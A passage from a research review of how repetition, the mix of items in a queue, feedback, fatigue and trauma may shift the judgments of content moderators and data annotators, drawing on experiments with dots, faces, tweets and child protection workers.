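Moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. This is a difference of 3.2 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 7.1%. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition made moderators more willing to accept a headline as true but had little effect on how well they could tell true from false. If their job had been to remove false claims, repetition would have led them to miss more false ones and wrongly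 remove fewer true ones.

This experiment is rare in combining working moderators, random assignment and answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Each moderator saw a random selection of the headlines in the first round, so differences in experience or temperament cannot explain why the repeated ones seemed truer. However, the experiment tested the effect of one earlier viewing in the same session, not of a career in moderation.

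The team then tested whether asking a different question at the first viewing would reduce the effect of repetition. A second group of 239 TaskUs moderators began by rating either how interesting or how accurate the 16 headlines were. The team had already tried the same procedure on the general public in both countries. The table shows the results for false headlines on the six-point accuracy scale, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows how much the accuracy question changed the effect of repetition.

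| Sample | People | Effect of repetition after judging interest | Difference made by judging accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskUs moderators | 239 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) | −0.15 (−0.28 to −0.02) |
| Public in India | 997 | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.07) |
| Public in the Philippines | 1,184 | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.11) |

Asking people to judge accuracy first removed the effect of repetition in all three samples. Repetition affected professional moderators about as much as everyone else. The result for moderators is less certain because their sample was smaller. Another 50 moderators started the experiment but did not finish, and the survey software did not record which question they had received. The two larger samples showed no sign that the accuracy question made people drop out, so dropout probably does not explain the moderators' result. Several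 of the researchers worked for TaskUs.

Employers may need to ask moderators to make a specific judgment when they first see an item. A general warning is probably not enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no reliable difference in the size of the effect between experiments that warned people some statements might be false and those that did not. Lin and colleagues suggest occasionally asking moderators to judge accuracy, even when that is not the main purpose of their review.

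Believing a false headline is also different from finding a violent video less serious. The headlines were about a pandemic, and the team did not test disturbing images or ask how harmful anything was. Moderators already compare each item with a written rule, which could protect their judgments of severity as the accuracy question protected participants' beliefs, but the experiments did not test that. Any protection may also extend only to what the rule covers. A moderator who checks a video for gore has no particular reason to check whether its claims are true, and could apply the violence policy correctly while slowly coming to believe a conspiracy theory.

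## Does the mix of material in the queue move the line by itself?

In laboratory experiments, changing the share of target items is enough to shift people's threshold for identifying them, even when the items are as neutral as coloured dots. Without feedback, people tend to widen a category as examples of it become rare and narrow it as examples become common. People who are told after every decision whether they were right usually do the opposite, so they miss more of the targets when targets are rare. These experiments measured judgments, not health, and nobody seems to have repeated them with content moderators, whose mix of material changes whenever a platform adjusts its filters.

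### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical research

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and decided whether each was blue. One group saw half of its dots from the blue end throughout. The other group's blue share stayed at 50% for 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

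The team named this prevalence-induced concept change, where prevalence means the share of target items in the stream. It also occurred with more complicated material. In one experiment, 48 students judged a series of 800 faces. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the series, the students began to see more of the ambiguous faces as threatening. In the last experiment, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

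The ethics experiment is the closest to moderation because the students read short texts and judged each one acceptable or not. But they had no written policy to apply, so they could decide for themselves what "unethical" meant.

The shift still occurred when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common. In another experiment, they told some students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. They gave others the same instruction and a chance to win $10 by being among the five most consistent participants. Both groups still widened the category. On the team's statistical measure, the students who could win money shifted about 30% less than those with no instruction, but the students who had only the instruction shifted about 27% more. Simply reminding moderators to be consistent may therefore fail to reduce the shift, and might even increase it.

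When the team instead raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, 22 students became less likely to call a given dot blue. Similarly, a moderator who moves from a mostly harmless queue to one full of violence might start to find borderline posts acceptable. Becoming more lenient after such a move doesn't necessarily mean that the moderator has become desensitized.

### Place in the range and rank in the queue

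Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, offers an explanation. It holds that people judge an item by its position between the mildest and most severe items they have seen, and by how many of those items it exceeds. In symbols:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judged severity. R is the item's place in the range, from 0 for the mildest item to 1 for the most severe. F is its rank, also from 0 to 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with the rank. For an item of severity s that ranks k-th from the bottom among n items:

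R = (s − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

F = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

Suppose a moderator gives both parts equal weight (w = 0.5) and flags anything with J above 0.5. The table shows what happens to a post of severity 4 in three invented queues of nine posts.

| Severities in the queue | R | F | J | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, **4**, 6, 10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 | Flag |
| 0, **4**, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.26 | Leave up |
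| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, **4**, 6, 20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.475 | Leave up |

The first two queues have the same range, but the post is worse than six of the other eight items in the first queue and only one in the second. The moderator therefore flags it in the mostly mild queue and leaves it up in the mostly severe one, even though the post, the rule and the cut-off are the same.

The third queue is the same as the first, except that its worst item is twice as severe. This lowers the post's place in the range enough for the moderator to leave it up. Levari tested a similar idea in 2022. According to Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, he found that widening the range of a category as the category became rarer reduced or eliminated the shift. For moderators, this would mean that judgments depend on more than the share of harmful posts, and that a few extreme videos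 could make everything else in a mild queue look less serious.

A second explanation is that each judgment depends partly on the previous items and the answers the person gave to them, and these small influences add up. On this account, people's categories can shift without their forming an impression of the whole queue. Researchers who measured these sequential effects while the mix stayed constant could predict from them how far people's categories would shift when the mix changed. One such influence is the contrast effect, the tendency to judge an item as milder after severe items and as more severe after mild ones.

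The two explanations are hard to separate. Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the shift in two experiments with colours and found that range-frequency theory could predict its size and timing. Criterion-setting theory, a rival model in which people keep adjusting their cut-off, could predict them too. Mühlbauer also asked people how similar colours looked, without asking them to name a category. Their answers changed when 90% of the colours came from one category, which suggests that the mix can alter how items appear as well as the labels people choose. It is unclear whether this also happens with violent videos.

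### Why people miss rare targets

Research on visual search points in the opposite direction. In experiments, people look for a target among other items, such as a T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30 or 40%.

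Their meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1 to 30% of trials and one with targets in 40 to 60%. When targets were rarer, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), so people needed more evidence before they reported a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The criterion rose further with larger drops in prevalence, and the team found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

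The average may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and the team had enough data to analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. But missing results are unlikely to change the direction of the shift. The team expects nearly all future studies to find a higher criterion when targets are rare, although some increases may be tiny.

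A higher criterion can be a sensible response to rare targets. If a missed harmful item and a wrong flag are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of harmful items and ln is the natural logarithm. Take again the imaginary rater who starts the job flagging 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones (d′ = 2.56, c = 0). That criterion is the best one when half of the items are harmful. If the share falls to 6%, the best criterion rises to 1.07, and a rater who adopts it flags only 58% of harmful items and about 1% of harmless ones. In 1,000 items, the total number of errors falls from 100 to 34, but the number of harmful items missed rises from 6 to 25.

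The formula gives a different best criterion if one kind of error is worse than the other. In this example, the best criterion returns to 0 if missing a harmful item is about 16 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one. For a video of child abuse, the ratio may well be higher than 16.

People also tend to give up a search sooner when targets are rare, and can miss targets that would have been obvious if they had kept looking. This matters most for long videos, since a short post leaves little to search. A moderator who expects to find nothing may skip through a recording and miss a few seconds of violence.

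### How feedback changes the direction

*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feedback could explain the opposite results. Participants judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In each set, 50% of the first 200 dots and 10% of the remaining 400 came from the blue end of the range. The analysis included 51 people.

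With feedback, participants called fewer dots blue once blue dots became rare, as in the search experiments. Without feedback, they called more dots blue, as the Harvard students had. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others stayed largely the same in both conditions, so the change was mainly in their threshold for calling a dot blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct themselves but have different information in the two conditions. The table shows what the rater from earlier, who flags 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, would do with 1,000 items at each of the experiment's two prevalence levels.

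| Share harmful | Items flagged | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 180 | 10 | 90 |

A rater who is trying to stay accurate can become more or less willing to flag, depending on whether they get feedback. Without feedback, the rater notices only that their flags have fallen from 500 to 180. They may suspect that their standards have slipped and start flagging more borderline items. With feedback, the rater learns that 90 of their 100 mistakes are wrong flags, and so becomes more reluctant to flag.

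Feedback can also affect later decisions. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who began without feedback counted a wider range of shapes as rounded when rounded shapes became rare. Those who had already judged a set with feedback did not widen the range afterwards, apparently because they kept the stricter standard they had learned.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) studied this carry-over using a medical image-labeling app. The 803 participants, many of them medical students, viewed skin marks in sets of 80 and judged whether each was cancer or a harmless mole. Cancer made up either 20% or 50% of each set. After a set with feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next set if the earlier one had contained few cancers, and more willing if it had contained many. The effect was as strong in the second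 half of the next set as in the first, and it did not reliably depend on how long people had waited between sets. Sets without feedback had no clear effect on later ones.

If moderators respond as Wolfe's participants did, training them on many examples of violations and telling them after each answer whether they were right would make them more likely to flag borderline posts when they start work. How long this effect would last is uncertain, because the app study covered only six days.

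Feedback doesn't always reverse the shift completely. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports an experiment in which people searched for a T among Ls. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback did not miss more, but they reported more targets that weren't there. In Wolfe's study, by contrast, the criterion without feedback was almost the same at both levels of prevalence.

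Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells when these were rare. The professionals changed less, so expertise may reduce the shift. Without feedback, the change was small or absent in both groups.

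The meta-analysis supports a role for feedback. The criterion rose by almost one standard deviation more in searches with feedback after every trial than in searches with none, although the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Feedback summarised after a whole set of trials, which is closer to the audit scores that moderators receive, made no reliable difference, but all six results for it came from a single publication.

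People can also learn without feedback that targets are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review experiments in which people who knew the prevalence became more reluctant to report rare targets, even though they received no feedback. People seem to widen a category most reliably when they have no feedback, don't know the prevalence and have no clear standard for what belongs, as when they judge whether a shade is blue rather than look for a T among Ls. Results are mixed for judgments between these extremes, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

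### How general is the effect?

Albrecht and Spektor doubt that widening a category as its members become rare is a basic feature of human thinking. In the body-size experiments they cite, young women called more bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common, but young men judging male bodies did not show the same shift. They suggest that social expectations may determine when categories shift. However, the title of the paper on men reports that their judgments did shift when muscular bodies became more common, so the effect may depend on which differences people care about.

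The result for women is also less certain than it first seemed. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, ran the body-size task with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and did not find a reliable shift. The replication team attributes this mainly to the choice of pictures, because women in the group whose mix changed saw very few bodies of ambiguous size. The team therefore does not treat the result as strong evidence against the effect. A study of moderators would have the same problem if it used only obvious violations and obviously harmless posts.

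Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories. When one category was rare, the network did not widen it, and correctly identified only 61% of the rare items, compared with nearly all of the common ones. This is weak evidence about people who work without feedback, because the network learned from correct labels. People who receive feedback also tend to miss rare targets.

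For moderators, the differences between tasks matter more than the doubts about generality. Most of the experiments used dots, faces, cells or letters, and the changes took place within minutes or days. No one knows whether the effects keep growing over months in the same queue or stop once a person has adapted to it.

### Moving moderators between rich and sparse queues

Filters can raise or lower the share of harmful material in a moderator's queue. Software that selects suspicious posts for review raises it, as in Tonneau and colleagues' estimate for hateful tweets. Similarly, Wolfe notes that cancer might be present in 0.5% of routine breast-screening images but is much more common in the images that doctors refer for a second look.

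Software that removes clear violations before a person sees them makes the queue sparser and takes away its most severe items. If it removed everything of severity 7 or above from the mostly severe queue in the earlier example, three posts would remain, with severities of 0, 4 and 6. The post of severity 4 would have an R of 0.67, an F of 0.5 and a J of 0.58, so a moderator who had left it up would flag it. Meta's plan to hand repetitive reviews of graphic content to AI could have this effect on the moderators who remain, if range-frequency theory applies to them.

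The accounts make different predictions for a moderator who changes queues:

| Account | After a move to a richer queue | After a move to a sparser queue |
|---|---|---|
| Range-frequency theory | More lenient on borderline posts, if the range stays the same | Stricter on borderline posts, if the range stays the same |
| Sequential effects | More lenient soon after the move, because severe posts more often come just before | Stricter soon after the move |
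| Low-prevalence effect | Flags more readily and misses fewer harmful posts | Flags less readily and misses more harmful posts |
| Desensitization | More lenient as exposure builds up | Remains lenient until the reaction recovers |

The feedback moderators get is probably too slow and patchy to produce the low-prevalence effect by itself. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, notes that real security work can't provide feedback on every decision, because if the right answers were already known, no human screener would be needed. Moderators usually learn about their mistakes later, through audits of a sample of their decisions.

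But moderators may know that violations are rare in their queue, and knowing this can make people reluctant to flag material even without feedback. Their written policy also sets a clearer standard than the Harvard students had for blue. The mix therefore seems most likely to have little effect on clear cases, such as a listed slur, and more effect on judgments that depend on words like "graphic" or "dehumanising". A queue with more violations should make moderators more lenient in those judgments, and probably also safety raters who judge by their own reaction.

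A moderator who changes queues may also keep an old threshold. Some of the novices in the blood-cell experiment first completed a set with feedback in which abnormal cells had become rare. They then judged a set without feedback in which half of the cells were abnormal. Their criterion was 0.83 in the first 60 trials of this second set and 0.91 in the last 60, so they remained reluctant to report abnormal cells even though these were now common. A moderator who moves from a queue with few harmful posts to one with many could similarly miss harmful posts for a while, but the second set lasted only 120 trials, a small part of a moderator's working day.

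Assigning several raters to each item may not solve the problem if they all see the same mix. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested this by combining people's labels for images. The combined labels had fewer errors in most conditions, but misses were still more common when targets were rare. Where individuals missed more than half of the targets, combining their labels did not reduce the miss rate. This follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. If three independent raters each miss 30% of harmful items, their majority vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, it misses about 65%.

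Lyu and colleagues suggest adding cases with known answers to medical professionals' work and giving immediate feedback on them. Employers could do the same for moderators and safety raters, but the team notes that the effects of such occasional feedback are unknown. The added cases would also change the mix. If they were all severe, they could make ordinary borderline posts seem milder, and they would expose moderators to more disturbing material.

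Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning moderators from one team to a queue with many harmful posts or one with few, then swapping them after a few weeks. Both queues would contain the same borderline posts, judged under the same policy. Researchers would need to vary feedback separately and keep the most severe posts equally severe in both queues, so that they could separate the effect of the share of harmful posts from the effect of the range of severity. If moderators' thresholds moved back within hours of the swap, the mix would be the likely cause. A change that persisted for weeks would fit desensitization better, although a threshold learned through feedback could also persist. Without such a test, a comparison between veterans on a violent queue and newcomers on a mild one can't distinguish the effect of years of exposure from the effect of each group's current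 queue.

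## Do labels drift as annotators work through hateful text?

In the closest experiment to this question, people became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as they worked through a batch of 50. No published study seems to have tested professional moderators repeatedly on equivalent posts, so nobody knows whether their judgments change in the same way over months. The studies below measured labels rather than health, and most of the annotators (people who label data, often to train AI systems) were members of the public who did the work briefly.

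### Fifty tweets in a row

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analyzed labels from 908 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The team randomly divided 3,000 tweets from an existing hate speech dataset into 60 batches of 50. Each person labeled one batch, deciding whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

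At the start of a batch, annotators labeled about 31% of tweets hateful and 59% offensive. By the fiftieth tweet, they were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label a tweet hateful and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive, relative drops of about 9% and 8%. Almost no annotators stopped early, so dropout doesn't explain the decline.

The team also varied how annotators answered the two questions. The table shows the percentage-point fall in how often annotators applied the labels between the first and fiftieth tweets, calculated from the published slopes. Asterisks mark statistically significant falls.

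| Condition | How annotators answered | Fall in hate labels | Fall in offensive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both questions on one screen | 1.9 | 5.9* |
| B | Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 1.5 | 5.3* |
| C | Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 3.4* | 6.8* |
| D | Hate speech for all 50 tweets, then offensive language for all 50 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| E | Offensive language for all 50 tweets, then hate speech for all 50 | 5.8* | 3.2 |

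Hate and offensive labels became rarer in all ten comparisons, but the size of the fall followed no clear pattern. Hate labels fell significantly only in the two conditions where annotators had already judged whether the tweet was offensive. Question order doesn't clearly explain the falls, though, because offensive labels fell significantly whether the offensiveness question came first, second or on the same screen. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the explanation, because annotators in every condition had to give two labels to 50 tweets.

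The effect is small compared with that of screen layout. In an earlier experiment by the same group, splitting the two questions across two screens changed the share of hateful and offensive labels by five to seven percentage points.

The fall in hate labels is also less certain than the published statistics suggest. All 15 people who labeled a batch saw its tweets in the same order. Random sorting should make early and late tweets equally hateful on average, but the later ones could have been slightly milder by chance. The published margins of error seem to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although they cover only 3,000 tweets. If the share of annotators who called a tweet hateful had a standard deviation of 25 points across tweets, the 95% margin around the 2.8-point fall would be about 3 points either way, not 1.4, and the fall could be due to chance. Beck and colleagues note that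 a failure of the randomization could have produced the downward slopes.

If the decline continued at that rate, hate labels would disappear after about 550 tweets, which is less than a day's work for many moderators. The decline must level off at some point, but the experiment stopped at 50 tweets and can't show when.

### Fatigue, dulled reactions or comparison?

Fatigue wouldn't necessarily lead annotators to apply fewer hate labels. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) review survey research in which tired or bored people take shortcuts. Some say yes to whatever they are asked, which would produce more hate labels. Others learn to say no when a yes leads to extra questions, but saying no didn't reduce the number of questions in the tweet experiment, because annotators had to answer both either way.

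Fatigue should mainly make annotators careless, and so worse at telling hateful text from other text, while desensitization should raise their threshold for labeling text as hateful. The overall share of hate labels isn't enough to distinguish the two effects.

In Conditions D and E, annotators went through the whole batch twice, which provides a rough test of whether fatigue or desensitization built up over the session. If either had, annotators should have applied labels less often at the start of their second pass than others did at the start of a first pass on the same question. This did not happen for hate speech, where the rate was 35.0% at the start of the second pass and 34.2% at the start of the first. The rate for offensive language was lower on the second pass, at 54.8% compared with 60.5%, but those annotators had just judged the same tweets for hate speech and may therefore have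 drawn a sharper line between the two categories.

A contrast effect could also contribute. If people judge tweets against the range they have seen, as range-frequency theory holds, later tweets should seem milder because annotators will have seen more extreme ones by then. Most of this change should come early in the batch, since new extremes become rarer. Contrast with the preceding tweet alone would not explain drift, because in a random order that tweet is on average as hateful at position 40 as at position 10.

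Researchers could use the study's public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, to test whether hate labels fell equally for clearly hateful and clearly harmless tweets, because it includes the number of people who had called each tweet hateful in the original dataset. It also includes annotators' answers about whether the task was boring, repetitive or depressing. Researchers would need a new experiment to separate desensitization from fatigue, in which some people first label 50 harmless tweets and others first label 50 hateful ones. To isolate contrast, they would also need to show each person the tweets in a different order.

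### Milder or more hateful tweets first

The group's earlier experiment provides better evidence of contrast. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues) describes how 1,007 people recruited through Prolific labeled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The task had six versions, with three wordings of the question, each with or without a "don't know" option. The published account is *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022).

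People labeled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when they had seen milder tweets first, and 33% of the time when they had seen more hateful ones first. This 18-point gap is more than six times the drop across a batch of 50 in the later experiment.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain the gap, because the middling tweets came in the middle of the task in both orders. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) treats this result as initial evidence of a contrast effect, and the decline over 50 tweets as a separate effect of time spent on the task.

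If about half of the participants saw each order, the 18-point effect is roughly three times the margin of error from sampling people. It is less certain that the result would hold for other tweets. The experiment used only 20, so the middle group must have been small, and a few unusually ambiguous tweets could have exaggerated the effect. The experiment also showed tweets in a deliberate order, whereas a moderator's queue usually mixes mild and severe posts.

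People who began with hateful tweets had also seen more severe material by the time they reached the middle ones, so very rapid desensitization would produce the same gap. A study could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the leniency fades after a run of mild tweets, just as it could after a change of queue. If it does fade, a moderator would be too lenient for a few minutes after a shocking post rather than all afternoon.

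### The same text weeks later

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, using a short definition, and to label them again two to eight weeks later. Half the texts were in German and half in English. In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the other language. Twenty-eight people completed both rounds, and the team analysed the 22 who had correctly labeled several obvious examples.

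On average, people gave 74.5% of the texts the same label both times, changing about 24 of their 96 labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.49. People were slightly more consistent when the language changed (76.9%) than when it stayed the same (72.3%), so translation doesn't explain the instability. They were no less consistent after longer gaps, although there was little data on this.

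By comparison, any two participants agreed on 64.2% of labels. A person's earlier label therefore matched their later one only about ten percentage points more often than another participant's label did.

The paper reports how often labels changed but not in which direction. The 24 changes could have been 12 each way, which would leave the threshold unchanged, or all 24 could have gone from hateful to harmless. The least consistent participant kept 20% of their labels. Someone answering at random both times would match more often than that, so this person may have confused the two answers or switched from calling most texts hateful to calling most of them harmless, or the reverse. The team has published the individual labels, so anyone could check.

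The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts, because individual changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. This is some indirect evidence against a large shared shift, since more majority labels should have changed if most participants had become more lenient. A smaller shift could still have occurred.

The participants spent less than 30 minutes on each round, so the study does not test long exposure, but it is useful for estimating how much labels vary without it. Suppose a moderator relabels 100 posts after six months and changes 25 labels. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the share of posts the moderator flags could easily rise or fall by up to ten percentage points by chance. The average change across 100 such moderators would vary by only about one point if their changes were independent. Researchers looking for a small effect of exposure therefore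 need many moderators, many repeated posts or both.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how to test whether labels drift in a particular direction, though not with hateful text. Two annotators labeled passages from research papers on language technology, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and the researchers hid 80 repeated items among them. One annotator gave 61 of the repeats the same label as before, and the other did so for 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. The researchers found no significant drift in either direction.

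For papers from 2026, however, the second annotator's use of "annoying" rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in another, labeled on a different day. A rise of that size would affect only three or four of the 80 repeated items, so it could easily have gone undetected. An employer who inserts a few dozen old posts into a moderator's queue could also miss a change that small.

### When practice looks like drift

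Annotators can also change their labels because they have learned the task. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), annotators worked in pairs to label posts. They knew Myanmar's politics but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. Their average agreement rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. A change like this could mean that annotators had started to apply the definition correctly.

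Better agreement doesn't prove better judgment, though. Two annotators who both stop flagging borderline posts will also agree more often.

Other research has looked for signs of fatigue in the order of the labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators as they labeled the sentiment of texts in several batches. On average, they gave the same label 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row in the training batch, and 1.7 to 1.9 times by the sixth or seventh batch. Two of the three showed a consistent increase. Those two also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply. The researchers interpret long runs as a sign of labeling on "autopilot".

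This measure would be harder to interpret for hate speech. If a careful annotator labels 30% of randomly ordered posts hateful, the average run of identical labels is about 2.4. If the annotator's threshold rises so that they label only 20% hateful, the average run grows to about 3.1, even if they consider every post as carefully as before. The same would happen if the queue became milder. Researchers would need to compare the observed run lengths with those expected from the annotator's overall share of hate labels.

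Some recent work has simulated drift instead of measuring it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses real tweets but simulated annotators, whose accuracy declines steadily, improves and then declines, or improves with practice. The paper describes the steady decline as the simplest form of the drift observed in abusive-language labeling, and cites Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that labels were unstable but not that annotators steadily got worse. The simulation is useful for testing software that decides when to rely on a human, but it provides no evidence about which way human labels drift.

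### Experienced and inexperienced raters

If long exposure changes moderators' thresholds, moderators and newcomers should judge the same posts differently. The largest comparison of moderators with the public is *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021), which covers 85,000 comments on the website of the German newspaper Rheinische Post. The newspaper's moderators had decided whether to publish each comment. Five crowdworkers then judged each one, and no crowdworker labeled more than 1,000. The sample included all 7,141 comments of up to 500 characters that the moderators had blocked, and a random selection of those they had allowed.

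Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that the crowd was stricter. But that depends on how many crowdworkers must reject a comment before it counts as rejected:

| Crowdworkers who rejected the comment | Comments | Also blocked by moderators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 28,833 | 4,634 |
| At least two | 11,193 | 2,808 |
| At least three | 4,516 | 1,516 |
| At least four | 1,628 | 686 |
| All five | 419 | 211 |

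The crowdworkers and the moderators differed in which comments they rejected, so neither group was simply more lenient. The crowd rejected four times as many comments as the moderators if one crowdworker's rejection is enough, but fewer if a majority is required. All five crowdworkers would have published 2,507 of the comments that the moderators blocked, and the moderators had allowed two thirds of the comments that a majority of crowdworkers rejected.

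Experience is only one possible reason for the difference between the moderators and the crowdworkers. The moderators were making real decisions for their employer, while the crowdworkers were following instructions for a research project. The dataset also doesn't include how long each moderator had worked there, so it can't be used to compare new moderators with long-serving ones.

Severity ratings could reveal more than decisions to block, because they depend less on an employer's rules. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) examined what makes one online harm worse than another. The researchers interviewed 40 experts from fields such as content moderation policy and mental health, along with 12 ordinary social media users, and asked them to sort harms by severity. The ordinary users' views were used to expand on and check those of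 the experts. Expertise in mental health or policy is a poor proxy, however, for years spent watching violent videos.

Even within one team, it can be hard to tell whether annotators disagree because they differ in exposure to the material or in familiarity with the instructions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones for the third round of labeling. Exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatizing fell to 39%, and the newcomer's agreement with each of the others was only slightly better than chance. The annotators had resolved disagreements through repeated discussion, which led the team to revise the guidelines. The returning pair may therefore have shared an interpretation of the guidelines that the newcomer could not have known. Because there was only one newcomer, the difference could also reflect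 that person's individual judgment.

Differences between people are a serious problem for any such comparison. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) found that the political views, personality and sexist attitudes of 109 annotators affected how accurately they labeled misogynistic tweets, as measured against experts' labels. Annotators' characteristics also affected how many tweets they called hate speech. Among the Rheinische Post crowdworkers, older people rejected more comments. Long-serving moderators are probably older than recruits, so they could seem stricter because of their age even if the job had made them more lenient. According to Beck, people whose first language was not English called fewer tweets hateful in the group's 2022 experiment. This difference would distort a comparison of outsourcing sites in different countries.

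Following the same moderators over time would avoid most of these problems, but researchers rarely have the necessary data. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of how annotators label hateful and offensive language, lists item order, changes within one annotator and the effect of annotation itself among its omissions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distressing work could shift the preferences of people who compare AI answers, but they have not measured such a shift. They note that the datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but less reliably identify raters, and usually lack a history of what each rater has seen. Platforms are better placed to do this research. Meta, for example, may have years of labels from the same people through its regular tests and audits.

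## Do distress and burnout change the decisions people make?

Distress seems to change some decisions, but not always in the same direction. In simulated interviews, child protection workers with more trauma symptoms were less likely to conclude that a child was at risk, while those who felt more anxious at the time were more likely to conclude this. People with PTSD tend to read ambiguous sentences as threatening, but they often do as well as other people on routine tasks. The studies below measured both distress and judgment, but none tested content moderators. They provide better evidence about trauma and short-term stress than about burnout.

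### Three predictions

Hypervigilance, a PTSD symptom in which a person constantly watches for danger, should lower a moderator's threshold for flagging content, while numbing and avoidance should raise it. Exhaustion should mainly make moderators worse at telling harmful content from harmless content.

PTSD includes both hypervigilance and avoidance, so it could push the same person toward flagging more or flagging less. Members of a team could also change in opposite ways. Suppose everyone on a team starts by flagging 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones (d′ = 2.56, c = 0). Half become hypervigilant and flag 95% and 20%, while the other half become numb and flag 80% and 5%. Together they flag 87.5% of harmful items and 12.5% of harmless ones, so an audit of the whole team would suggest slightly weaker discrimination (d′ = 2.30) and an unchanged threshold (c = 0), even though every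 member's threshold had moved.

### Child protection workers

Child protection workers decide whether a child is in danger and record their decision on an official form. In *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers*, Regehr and LeBlanc (2017) review four of their own group's experiments. One involved 96 child protection workers from 12 offices. Each worker interviewed two actors playing mothers, for 15 minutes each. In one case, a daycare provider had reported welts on an infant. In the other, an older child had told their school about physical abuse. Only some of the mothers were confrontational.

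After each interview, the workers completed two forms they already used in their jobs, the Ontario Risk Assessment Measure and the Ontario Safety Assessment. They also answered questionnaires about trauma symptoms and about critical incidents at work, such as the death of a child or an assault. About a third had high or severe symptoms.

| Workers with more... | Judged the risk to the child as... | Published result |
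|---|---|---|
| Critical incidents in their career | Lower on the risk form, with no reliable difference on the safety form | Correlation of −0.25 |
| Trauma symptoms | Lower on the safety form | t = 4.12, p ≤ 0.001 |
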